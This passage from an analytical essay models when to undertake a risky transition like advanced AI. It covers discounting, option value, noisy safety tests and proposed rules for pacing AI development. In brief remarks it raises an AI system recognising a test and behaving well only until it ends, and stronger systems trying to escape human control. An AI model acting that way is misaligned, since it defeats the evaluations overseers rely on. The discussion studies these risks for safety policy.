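The burden on the present generation is a serious concern, but a discount rate is an odd way to limit it, because it also treats people born in 300 years as less important than people born in 200. Giving extra weight to people alive today limits that burden directly and leaves later generations equal to each other.

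*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* argues more modestly that a positive rate is rational because risks outside a model may affect future outcomes, and that this also weakens some objections about excessive demands. This makes sense for a model that leaves out the chance of extinction. A timing model already includes that chance as the background hazard, so only risks the modeller has left out could justify an additional rate.

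### What economists recommend

The best evidence on expert opinion comes from *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018), a survey of academics who had published on discounting in leading economics journals. The survey asked what discount rate an international organisation should use for public projects that affect future generations, over periods of more than 100 years. Of the 627 academics contacted, 185 gave numerical answers.

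The respondents agreed surprisingly well about the social discount rate. Their median recommendation was 2%, and more than three-quarters found that figure acceptable. But they disagreed about the rate of pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1%, and the highest was 8%. About 38% gave a rate between 0 and 0.1%. Drupp and colleagues therefore reject the claim by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that there is a broad consensus for a rate of pure time preference at or near zero.

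The experts' agreement on 2% does little to help choose a transition date, because the timing model needs the pure rate, on which they are divided. In the example for humanity with a very large prize, their most common answer for the pure rate gives a wait of 38 years, the median 21 and the mean 15. Most respondents also didn't follow the simple Ramsey formula, and many mentioned complications it omits, such as uncertainty and the growing scarcity of environmental goods. Their views on public projects may not fully apply to an event that could end in extinction.

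Bostrom describes 3% as a medium discount rate. That may be reasonable for discounting money, but it is six times the survey's median for the pure rate. Discounting at 0.5% hardly changes the best date for people alive today. The wait rises from 9.4 years to 9.7 if life is equally good after success, and falls from 9.2 to 8.7 if it is twice as good. The pure rate therefore matters far more if we count future generations than if we count only people alive today.

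### Declining rates and broken plans

A discount rate doesn't have to be constant. If it declines on fixed calendar dates, say from 3% before 2060 to 1% afterward, people who make a plan today will still agree with it later, as long as they learn nothing new. But if the rate depends on how far away a benefit is, they may come to disagree with their own plan, because in 2059 they will apply a different rate to 2060 than they do now.

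The special obligations that Mogensen defends have this effect, since every generation is closest to its own children. The philosopher John Broome considers such reversals incoherent. Mogensen replies that one person can be inconsistent over time, but a society consists of different people at different times, who may reasonably have different loyalties. This answers the charge of irrationality well, but it doesn't make a long-term plan more likely to survive.

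Individuals can also reverse their own plans. Under hyperbolic discounting, people discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to go swimming but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain this hesitation, which would be absurd for any other decision. A person facing a dangerous transition might similarly postpone it each time the planned date arrives.

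We can reproduce this in the basic model with a simple form of hyperbolic discounting. Suppose that preparation has stopped working and the transition risk is stuck at 35%. Life is equally good after success, and the pure rate is 3%. Without any further discounting, people should cross at once, because the risk is below the 44% at which never crossing becomes better. But now suppose they also give half weight to everything after the coming year:

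| Planned crossing date | Value as judged today, in discounted years |
|---|---|
| Now | 10.90 |
| Next year | 10.99 |
| In two years | 10.91 |
| Never | 9.58 |

Crossing next year looks slightly better than crossing now, because the transition then can't ruin the coming year. It also looks better than crossing at any later date. But when next year comes, the table is the same, so people again decide to wait a year. They end up never crossing, although they never prefer that outcome and, by their present judgment, it is 12% worse than crossing immediately.

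Preparation normally prevents endless delay. If it removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, starting from 50%, people who reconsidered once a year would make the transition after 13 years instead of 11. Eventually the danger of making it in the coming year becomes too small to justify another postponement. Endless delay is a threat mainly once the risk has levelled off, when further waiting also achieves least.

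The same bias can cause haste instead. If life after success were ten times as good, people would plan to cross in four years, at a risk of 33%. But the improvement would begin as soon as they crossed, and as it came closer they would become less willing to wait for it. They would actually cross after two years, at a risk of 41%.

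## Learning while waiting, and what irreversibility adds

The people in the last example change their plans because their preferences shift as the date gets closer. New information is a better reason to change a plan.

Preparation lowers the transition risk, whereas information shows how high the risk already is. Suppose the risk is either 10% or 90%, and both are equally likely. A perfect test would show 10% half the time and 90% the other half, so the average risk would stay at 50%, but people could choose a different date in each case. Bostrom points out that safety work usually provides some of both benefits, and his main models combine them in a single rate of progress. A model that separates them has to find a policy, which is a rule for what to do after each possible piece of news, instead of a single date.

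### Quasi-option value

Economists first studied the value of waiting for new information in decisions about the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the idea of quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

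In a made-up example, a government can dam a valley now, dam it later or leave it wild. The dam would bring a benefit of 1 in the first period and 6 in the second. The wild valley is worth nothing in the first period and either 10 or 0 in the second, with equal probability. The government may find out which before it has to choose again.

| Choice in the first period | What happens in the second | Average total |
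|---|---|---|
| Build the dam | The dam stays | 7 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | Build, since 6 is more than an average of 5 | 6 |
| Wait and learn | Keep the valley if it is worth 10, build if it is worth 0 | 8 |

The government should build now if it won't learn anything and wait if it will. The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two rows, which is 2. This is more than the 1 the government gives up by not building immediately.

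In general, the quasi-option value is

E[max{B(wild, θ), B(dam, θ)}] − max{E[B(wild, θ)], E[B(dam, θ)]}

Here B is the second-period benefit, θ is the unknown fact and E means the average over its possible values. The first term is the average benefit when the best action is chosen for each value of θ. The second is the highest average benefit from a single action chosen without knowing θ. The difference can't be negative, because someone who learns θ can always ignore it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, adds that the difference doesn't depend on risk aversion. An older concept of option value did depend on it, so Arrow and Fisher called theirs "quasi-option value".

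Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the example, a government that expected to learn nothing would build the dam at once, for a total of 7. Learning raises the best available total to 8, so the value of information is only 1.

### The investment threshold

Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in their 1994 book. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 and earns $100 this year. From next year on, it will earn either $150 or $50 a year forever, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, its expected earnings are worth $1,100 today, so a company following the usual rule would build it for an expected profit of $100.

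But the firm can wait a year and build only if the news is good. The factory would then be worth $1,650, for a profit of $650. Given an even chance of good news, and discounted by a year, that profit is worth $295 today, so waiting is worth nearly three times as much as building now.

The firm loses a year's earnings by waiting, so it shouldn't always wait. If earnings still either rise or fall by half, it should build at once when the expected earnings are worth at least 1.7 times the cost. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) finds in simulations with reasonable assumptions that it can be best to wait until benefits are twice the cost.

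Fisher argues that this option value and quasi-option value are formally equivalent. Neither the ability to postpone nor the information is valuable to the firm without the other. The amounts depend on the comparison. In the factory example, the option to postpone adds $195 to the value of a now-or-never choice, while the news adds $205 to the value of waiting a year.

A transition can similarly be better than nothing but not yet worth undergoing. In Bostrom's basic example, going ahead beats never going ahead at any risk below 97%, but it is best to wait until the risk falls to the stopping threshold of 19%. The gap between these figures comes entirely from preparation, because the basic model has no uncertainty to resolve.

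### When learning justifies delay

Waiting to learn makes sense when the consequences are uncertain, the commitment is hard to undo, and news that could change the decision will arrive in the meantime. The expected improvement in the decision must also outweigh what is lost by delaying.

Learning while waiting also requires information that arrives whether or not people commit to the transition. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning" and note that Arrow and Fisher assumed it. If people can learn only by going ahead, they learn nothing by waiting, which is one reason to consider making the transition in stages.

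Later economists showed that the prospect of learning doesn't always favour a smaller commitment now. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) states that the original result covers all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise linearly with the size of the investment. Epstein found in 1980 that the result could fail when benefits are nonlinear and the decision is how much to invest.

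One of his examples is a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterward. If workers and machines are hard enough to substitute for each other, a firm that expects to learn the price before hiring should buy more machines than one that doesn't. Without the extra machines, it couldn't take full advantage of a high price by hiring more workers.

Narain and colleagues think economists have exaggerated these exceptions. They show that two conditions others had treated as necessary for the result are only sufficient, so the result can hold without them. They also argue that it holds in Epstein's example under a broader definition of flexibility. But *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result still fails when people are very reluctant to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

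A single crossing is an all-or-nothing choice, so Arrow and Fisher's argument applies to whether to cross before expected news arrives. But the argument doesn't imply that people who can learn will cross later on average.

### What a perfect test is worth

In this example, the transition risk is again either 10% or 90%, with equal probability. In both cases, preparation removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The background hazard is 2.5% a year, and only the chance of living to see a successful transition counts.

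| True risk today | Plan without a test | Chance of success | Plan with a free, perfect test | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Wait 9 years | 77% | Cross now | 90% |
| 90% | Wait 9 years | 52% | Wait 15 years | 56% |
| Average | 9 years | 64% | 7 years | 73% |

Without a test, people should act on the average risk of 50%, which again means waiting about nine years. That wait is too short if the risk is actually 90%, and much too long if it is 10%, which is already below the 19% threshold.

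The test raises the overall chance of success by about nine percentage points. Nearly four-fifths of that improvement comes from the good case, where people no longer waste nine years waiting. The rest comes from delaying a dangerous transition, which helps only a little because people were already going to wait nine years and the test adds six more.

Waiting ten years for a test result still gives a 66% chance of success, slightly better than crossing after nine years without the result. In this example, waiting is worthwhile if the result will arrive within about 11.5 years. The prospect of a test can therefore lengthen the wait, even though a test available today shortens it on average.

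### When no result would change the choice

A test has no value if people would do the same thing after every result. Suppose preparation has stopped, so the only choice is between crossing now and never crossing. On Bostrom's assumptions, crossing gives an average of 140 years of life even at a 90% risk of death, compared with 40 from never crossing. People would therefore cross whether the test showed a 10% or a 90% risk.

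The test would matter slightly if the risk in the bad case were above the 97% break-even point. If the two possible risks were 10% and 99%, people with a perfect test would cross only in the good case. Their average life expectancy would be 650 years, compared with 637 without the test.

The same test is more useful when success brings a smaller gain. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, people facing a now-or-never choice without a test would refuse an average risk of 50% and keep their 40 years. A perfect test that showed whether the risk was 10% or 90% would let them go ahead at 10% and refuse at 90%, for an average life expectancy of 47 years.

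The same thing can happen when the risk is low. If preparation is still working at 10% a year, but the risk is known to be either 5% or 15%, both possibilities are below the threshold, so people should cross immediately without testing first. To decide whether more testing is worthwhile, a modeller should therefore first write down what people would do after each result.

### Bostrom's testing model

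Bostrom adds a less reliable test to his multiphase model, in which safety progress is fastest just after a system capable of the transition exists. The true starting risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the decision-maker initially considers these values equally likely.

Researchers run a test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another 20%. If the true risk at that moment is r, the system fails with probability r and passes with probability 1 − r. The decision-maker then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each risk level, multiplying it by that level's value of 1 − r after a pass or r after a failure, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

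By the time researchers run the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass would lower it to about 24%, and a failure would raise it to 64%. One result can therefore change the estimate a lot, but a pass is much less useful for distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because a system would pass 90% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. Bostrom describes the tests as better at separating "clearly terrible" from "not obviously terrible".

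To find the best policy, he works backward from the last possible date in steps of 0.05 years. At each step, he compares the value of launching with the value of waiting, given the probabilities the decision-maker would hold then. The value of waiting already includes the value of what future tests might reveal, so adding a separate quasi-option value would count the same benefit twice.

Bostrom compares this policy with the best fixed pause for someone who starts with the same beliefs but never runs a test. The table shows three of his eight scenarios. The percentages in the first column are yearly falls in risk during the five years after the burst of progress. The last row also gives the yearly fall for the 20 years before the system exists.

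| Scenario | Average pause without tests | Average pause with tests | Average risk at launch without tests | Average risk at launch with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System exists now, later progress 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| System exists now, later progress 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 3.0% |
| System 20 years away, progress 10% before and after | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

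Testing lengthens the average pause and makes the launch safer in the first scenario, while in the second it shortens the pause and makes the launch slightly riskier. Both changes are improvements, because the time people save in the second scenario is worth more than the added risk. In the third, earlier research has already made most systems fairly safe, and a few noisy tests add almost nothing.

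Tests also take time to provide reassurance. In the first scenario, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system with a true starting risk of 1%, 4.9 years for one with a risk of 50%, and 8.9 years for one with a risk of 99%. If the decision-maker knew those risks from the start, the best pauses would be zero, 1.3 and 6.3 years. The extra time probably comes partly from waiting for further tests, some of which only confirm that the risk is high.

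Bostrom says the small gains in utility reflect his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. Real tests could also help researchers prepare by showing them what to fix, a benefit his model leaves out.

### Misleading tests and ignored results

Bostrom's tests are noisy, but he assumes that a dangerous system is more likely to fail them, that the decision-maker knows exactly how much more likely, and that passing one by luck doesn't make passing the next more likely. A system with a constant 50% risk would pass five such tests in a row only about 3% of the time. But if all five tests miss the same flaw, or the system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, five passes may be no better evidence than one.

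Suppose the test in the two-case example is no longer perfect. It still always passes the 10% system, but it also passes the 90% system half the time. People who know this should wait about six more years after a pass, because the average risk is still 37%. Their overall chance of success is 66%, barely above the 64% they could get without the test.

People who believe the test is perfect will cross as soon as the system passes. Their chance of success is 61.5%, lower than if they had never run the test. In this example, trusting the test completely does more harm than good if it misses more than about 37% of dangerous systems.

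False alarms also lower the chance of success, but by less than missed dangers do. If the test wrongly labels the 10% system as dangerous and people wait 15 years, their chance of success falls from 90% to 68%. If it wrongly clears the 90% system and they make the transition immediately, their chance falls from 56% to 10%.

Bostrom notes that a test's value depends crucially on whether decision-makers are "willing and able" to respond to the results. A developer that launches despite a failed test has the same chance of success as one whose test missed the danger. With a perfect test, testing first and then deciding is better than a fixed nine-year wait only if there is at least a 63% chance that the developer will actually wait after a bad result. Below that threshold, the fixed wait does better because it guarantees nine years of preparation in the dangerous case.

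If people wait longer after bad news but still wait nine years after good news, their chance of success is 66% instead of 73%. A regulator that can only add delay would therefore lose most of the benefit a perfect test offers people alive today.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

Nobody can undo a catastrophic transition, so uncertainty favours waiting if those who wait can be sure of being able to go ahead later. It may not if waiting risks losing that option. In the valley example, uncertainty favours waiting because the government can build the same dam in the second period. But suppose that a flood in the first period may permanently ruin the valley for both the dam and wildlife, and that building the dam now would prevent it. If the chance of a flood is more than one in eight, the government should build immediately, even though it gives up the chance to learn.

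People who die during a wait lose their chance of a successful transition as permanently as people who die in a failed one. At a background hazard of 2.5% a year, a fifth of the people alive today would die during a nine-year wait. They could not benefit from the new information if it then turned out that the transition risk was only 10% all along.

Environmental economists face a similar problem, with irreversibility on both sides. Ecological damage can be permanent, which favours strict policies early. But a power station can't recover the money it spends on equipment to meet a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, which favours waiting before imposing the rule. Sims notes that the effect of these economic commitments is often larger than the effect of irreversible environmental damage. So we have to ask how likely each mistake is, how much harm it would do, and whether the expected information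 could prevent it, as well as whether it is permanent.

The answer for a transition depends on whose losses count. A catastrophe that kills everyone ends humanity's prospects, but if some people die of ordinary causes during a wait, others can still make the transition later. For humanity as a whole, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting is therefore very unlikely to prevent a later transition. In the two-case example, the best wait without a test is about 38 years. With a perfect test, it is 22 years if the risk today is 10% and 43 years if it is 90%.

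The test then raises humanity's chance of success only from 95.4% to 95.9%. People who can wait for decades will have removed most of the risk by the time they make the transition, whichever case they started in, so finding out early is worth much less to them than to people who might not live that long.

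## Crossing in stages or at a controlled rate

If people can learn about a transition only by starting it, they have to decide how far to go at first, how fast to move and where to stop along the way. Modelling this choice means adding up the danger along the whole path instead of at a single crossing date.

### Adding up the danger along a path

Gan measures progress by a capability index, F, which runs from 0 at the start of the transition to 1 at the end. Suppose developers advance by a small amount dF, and this takes them dt months. They incur the state hazard h(F) for each month and the step hazard k(F) for each unit of capability gained, so this stretch of the path adds

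h(F) × dt + k(F) × dF

If t′(F) is the number of months they spend per unit of capability, then dt = t′(F) × dF. Adding up all the stretches gives the cumulative hazard:

H = ∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Speed appears only in the first, so going slower adds state hazard but does not change the step hazard.

In a made-up case, a technology passes through three levels before reaching a final, safe one. The state hazard is 0.2% a month at the first level, 1% at the second and 4% at the third. Leaving the first level adds a step hazard of 0.05, leaving the second adds 0.10 and leaving the third adds 0.20. Nobody learns anything on the way.

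| Months spent at each level | State hazard | Step hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 40% |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 48% |
| 12 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 62% |

Going more slowly raises the risk here unless developers learn how to reduce it, and the level at which they learn matters a lot. Suppose developers who normally spend six months at each level stop for an extra six, and their research during the stop then cuts all later hazard by 30%. Stopping at the first level adds only 0.012 of hazard, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 48% to 38%. Stopping at the third level adds 0.24, and the chance rises from 48% to 57%. Even perfect research wouldn't justify stopping at the third level, because it could remove only the remaining 0.20 of hazard, which is less than the stop adds.

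### Cutting a dangerous step in two

Breaking a step into smaller ones doesn't by itself make it safer. A step with a 20% risk has a cumulative hazard of 0.223. Each half has a hazard of 0.112, or a risk of 10.6%, and the chance of surviving both halves is still 80%. If people stop in between, they also face the state hazard of being halfway.

The stop has to achieve more than the same work would have achieved beforehand. Suppose a year of research removes 30% of all later hazard. Doing it before the first half raises the chance of surviving the whole step from 80% to 86%. Doing it between the halves raises the chance to only 83%, because people have already taken half the risk without the benefit of the research. To reach 86%, research at the halfway point would have to remove 60% of the remaining hazard, twice the original share. This could happen if researchers learn what they are dealing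 with by studying the halfway system, which is the idea behind Bostrom's late pause.

### How Gan's model works

Gan applies this accounting to his scenario of AI development, which takes 18 months at full speed. A company's computing power ("compute") doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% to make its models more capable, and 5% for safety research.

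Capability grows faster when more compute goes into capability research, but with diminishing returns, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed. It also grows faster as the models get better, because they do some of the research. By the end, the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against every later hazard. The hazard at any moment is

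[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where speed is the capability gained per month. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. At the usual 5% share, a month of research adds 0.086, which removes the 8.3% of later hazard mentioned earlier.

The regulator promises that the monthly hazard will not exceed a ceiling, c, and that each level of capability will arrive at most 12 months late. The deadline applies to every level because a rival could overtake at any of them. The model includes the rival only through this deadline.

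The ceiling works as a speed limit. Rearranging the hazard formula shows that the fastest speed it allows is

(c × e^S − h(F)) / k(F)

More safety knowledge raises the maximum speed at which the company can go. But if the state hazard alone is above the ceiling, that maximum is negative, and even stopping completely won't bring the hazard back under the ceiling. The company therefore has to plan its path around the ceiling long before the hazard reaches it.

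### Can the regulator keep both promises?

The ceiling in Gan's scenario is a hazard of 4.9% a month, shared among three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve that hazard nearly six times to reach the ceiling.

If the company put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole job about 17. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for development at full speed plus 12 of delay, so there is time to spare if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it were less than 57% as productive, the job would take more than 30 months, and the company could not keep both promises under any policy.

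That is a minimum, because a company that uses everything for safety research never develops anything. Gan's proposal for doing both is to learn first and then replay the usual development path:

1. For 12 months, the company stops advancing its models, serves no customers and puts all its compute into safety research.
2. It then follows the full-speed path exactly, a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it needs only 12.5% of it for capability research instead of 50%. The other 87.5% goes to safety research until the end.

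The first year adds little risk because the starting model has a state hazard of only about 0.2% a month. The policy meets both commitments as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. The chance of catastrophe under the policy is 8% at that minimum and 2% at the assumed productivity.

Gan compares the 8% with the 75% risk at full speed, but the 75% is calculated at the assumed research productivity, so the two figures describe different cases. Weaker research also raises the risk at full speed, to 94% at half the assumed productivity.

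In exchange for this safety, customers get no services for 30 months, which includes all of the first two years. Over five years, they lose only 13% of services, because growing compute and better models make the later years worth much more than the early ones. A regulator who is confident of the assumed productivity can choose a version that withholds less from customers. The company then learns for 7.5 months and afterwards splits its compute into 21% for capability, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. Customers lose 4.1% of five-year services and still lose about half of the first two years', and the risk of catastrophe goes back up to 8%.

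Gan doesn't count ordinary deaths against the policy. At today's death rate, a bit under 1% of the people now alive would die during a year's delay. Counting these deaths wouldn't change the conclusion even for someone who cares only about existing people, because the policy lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 70 percentage points at the assumed productivity.

### Where the numbers come from

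Gan took the 18 months, the 75%, the 12-month deadline and a target of 40% from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026 that the group wrote in about a week. The group says it is "highly uncertain" about how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to control, and offers the numbers "for the sake of example".

The 40% estimate matters most because Gan derives the productivity of safety research from it. The AI Futures Project guessed that a good system of risk assessment could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40% without losing the lead to China. Gan models that system as a 12-month pause at the very start, with safety research continuing at its usual share and compute standing still. To match the 40% estimate, the research must reduce the later hazard by 8.3% a month, which leaves about 36% of it after a year.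 That lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds 0.02, and the total corresponds to a 40% risk.

I don't find this step convincing. The AI Futures Project expected its system to work partly by making companies withdraw misaligned models, choose safer but more expensive designs, and monitor their systems more closely. But Gan credits the whole improvement to a year of ordinary safety research. If much of the improvement would have come from those measures, research is less productive than 8.3% a month, and the margin between 100% and 69% is not very wide.

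Some of the other assumptions matter less. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25%, 10% or 5%, and lowers the ceiling to match, the required productivity stays at 69%. If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the required productivity falls to 59% of a newly fitted value, but customers lose 43% of five-year services under the policy instead of 13%.

### Four ways to slow down

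The AI Futures Project proposes four kinds of rule for controlling the pace of AI development in the United States. It would start with the simplest and work towards the ones that are harder to run well, using only one of the middle two:

- A temporary pause on improving the most capable models, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so that they gain little by passing off capability work as safety work.
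- A rule that companies may use AI for AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- A limit on risk, such as 1% existential risk per company per month, which independent assessors with inside access would estimate in advance.

The group calls the risk limit its best guess at the ideal system but admits that 1% a month is "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

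Gan tested versions of all four, each adjusted to delay development by a year. In the table, full speed always carries a 75% risk. The last column shows the results if safety research is only a quarter as productive.

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe | If research is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 60% |
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety | 20% | 54% |
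| Pause, with all compute going to customers | 63% | 69% |
| Monthly risk limit | 65% | over 99% |
| Only older models for AI research | 68% | 87% |

The rules that put compute into safety research early do best. When research is weak, they still reduce the risk, while the last two rules increase it.

Gan's ceiling limits the hazard in each month but not the number of months, so it doesn't limit the total risk. A hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, so a company can obey the rule and still be as dangerous as one at full speed. At full speed, the hazard doesn't reach the ceiling until month 13, so the rule mostly slows companies down when their existing models are already dangerous.

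The AI Futures Project thinks delay should come late, because time is much more valuable once smarter AI can help with safety work. It objects that fixed compute shares add most of their extra time at low levels of capability. Both positions depend on how fast safety research improves. If the productivity of that research triples over the period, Gan's risk limit lowers the chance of catastrophe to 10%, slightly better than the compute shares do. In a separate case, where safety research gains from the growing stock of compute instead of from better models, the limit lowers the risk to about 1%.

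Gan's version of the limit is also cruder than the one the group has in mind. His company can respond only by slowing down and moving compute into safety research, not by taking a dangerous model out of use, which would reduce the state hazard directly. These results are a good reason not to rely on a monthly limit alone, but they don't show that risk assessment is a bad way to control the pace.

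### Slowing down when nobody learns anything

If safety research achieves nothing, a slower path is more dangerous under the accounting formula. In that case, Gan's minimum compute shares, which stretch development from 18 months to 30, raise the risk by about 5 percentage points. The rule about older models raises it by 17, because it slows development most near the end, when the state hazard is highest.

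A pause is different because compute keeps growing while the company waits. When development resumes, the company has more compute at each level than it would have had without the pause, so it passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 of cumulative hazard during the wait and removes 0.20 afterwards, which lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points even though nobody learns anything during the pause. If the pause begins after about month 13, it raises the risk.

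I wouldn't put much weight on this benefit, because it assumes that a big jump in capability is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. Many people who worry about pauses fear that a fast jump is more dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could lead to a very fast and dangerous burst of development when an international agreement ends.

### Does faster progress lower the total risk?

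Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask the same question about technological progress as a whole. They find that the growth rate that minimises existential risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

Part of the reason is the first integral in the accounting formula, since faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), bringing risky experiments forward leaves their total risk unchanged. Going faster increases that risk only when the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that doubling the rate more than doubles the hazard per month.

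A simple version shows how this gives a best speed. Suppose the whole path takes T months, the state hazard is a constant h per month, and the step hazard per month rises with the square of the speed. The cumulative hazard is then

H = h × T + c/T

where c measures how dangerous haste is. This is lowest at T = √(c/h), when the two parts are equal. If h is 1% a month and c is 5.76, the best duration is 24 months, with a total risk of 38%. Taking 12 months or 48 gives 45%. As the state hazard gets smaller, the best path gets longer, but any state hazard at all means that there is a point beyond which going slower is worse.

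Whether speed is dangerous depends on c, and nobody knows its value for AI. A company that trains a new model before it understands the last one probably takes a bigger risk per step than one that moves slowly. If so, Gan's step hazard, which doesn't depend on speed, understates the risk of fast development.

There are other reasons not to read the result as advice to hurry AI. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a "sector-neutral acceleration", which speeds up protective technologies along with dangerous ones, rather than only the most dangerous technology. They also say that acceleration can increase risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration itself adds directly to the danger. Goff (2025) adds that in their model acceleration can reduce long-term risk and still shorten civilisation's life expectancy, because the dangers come sooner and civilisation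 ends sooner if it doesn't survive them.

A participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspects that the argument fails if the peak of risk is high enough, as it might be for advanced AI. If people are at a fairly safe level today, growth raises their risk before lowering it. In the three-level example, the levels after the first add a total hazard of 0.65. The hazard at the first level is 0.2% a month, so people could stay there for 27 years before running the same risk. They can't stay forever if they want to survive in the long run, but 27 years is a lot of time to prepare. The same participant suggests spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth, which would lower the peak.

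### Using a technology a little to learn about it

In these models, people learn through research. They can also learn by using the technology on a small scale. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study a technology that many sectors could adopt while society gradually learns how harmful it is. They find that adoption should be gradual and accelerate over time. If the possible damage is proportional to the technology's productivity gains, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, presumably because there is more to lose from discovering the harm too late.

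Here is a made-up example with ten sectors. Each sector that adopts the technology gains 1 a year if it is harmless and loses 3 a year if it is harmful. The chance that it is harmful is 20%, and a year of use in any one sector will settle the question. Over ten years, the expected totals are:

| Plan | If adoption is permanent | If sectors can drop the technology |
|---|---|---|
| All ten sectors adopt now | 20 | 74 |
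| One sector adopts now, the rest after a year if it is harmless | 67 | 72 |
| No sector ever adopts | 0 | 0 |

When adoption is permanent, starting with one sector is far better, because the other nine avoid the loss if the technology turns out to be harmful. When sectors can drop the technology, they may as well all adopt at once. Gradual adoption is therefore most valuable for technologies that are hard to withdraw. Unregulated firms may still adopt too fast, because they don't bear all the damage they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman find that regulating every sector alike reduces this problem but generally doesn't eliminate it.

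Gans (2024) also asks how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, and contrasts his question with Acemoglu and Lensman's precautionary reason for delay. The answer depends heavily on where information about the harms comes from. In the example, if a year of research could settle the question without anyone using the technology, no sector would need to adopt it first. If the question can be settled only through use, society learns nothing by waiting, and starting early on a small scale is better than waiting or adopting everywhere.

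If a transition could kill everyone, its first stage is dangerous too. Suppose again that the risk is either 10% or 90%, with equal probability, and that preparation removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Without any information, the best plan for people alive today is to wait nine years, which gives a 64% chance of success. A free, perfect test raises that to 73%. If the only test is to take the first tenth of the transition today, which reveals the true risk to anyone who survives it, the chance of success is 67%, so the danger of the first stage cancels about two-thirds of the benefit of the information. If the first stage is more than about a sixth of the transition, taking it today is worse than waiting nine years without a test.

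### When stages don't help

A good first stage is contained, so that a failure in one place doesn't spread everywhere, and informative, so that its results help predict how later stages will go. With a dangerous technology, the first stage can lack both qualities.

The danger may arrive abruptly. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the last three months. People who survived the first 15 months, which carry a 29% risk, might reasonably feel reassured, but they would still face a 65% risk in the remaining three. If all the danger lay at a single threshold, a perfect record before it would be no evidence of safety beyond it. Checking afterwards is no use if the first failure is irrecoverable, which is one reason the AI Futures Project wants assessors to estimate risk in advance.

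Harm can also take longer to appear than the stage lasts. Suppose it takes three years to show, and developers move to a new stage every year. They will be in the fourth stage before they learn that something was wrong with the first. They could wait three years at each stage instead, but ten stages would then take 30 years. At an existential hazard of 0.08% a year, humanity would lose about 2% of its chance of success over that time. The people alive today would lose far more, since about three in ten of them would die in the meantime at the death rates in the life table. So the choice of whose interests count affects how carefully we should test, as well as when to cross.

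Finally, the early stages may be too unlike the last one. We learn little from a weak AI system that can't escape human control about whether a stronger one would try. The policy of learning first depends most on the stages being alike, because researchers do a full year of work on the weakest model. Gan finds that if half of what they learn stops being useful by the end, the policy needs safety research to be 107% as productive as he assumes, up from 69%. The regulator's promises would then fail even if every number taken from the AI Futures Project were right.

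## Choosing a date when the parameters are unknown

Gan's regulator has to commit to a rule without knowing how productive safety research is. Anyone who uses a timing model has the same problem with most of its inputs. Guesses at the yearly fall in transition risk, for example, range from about 2% to more than 60%.

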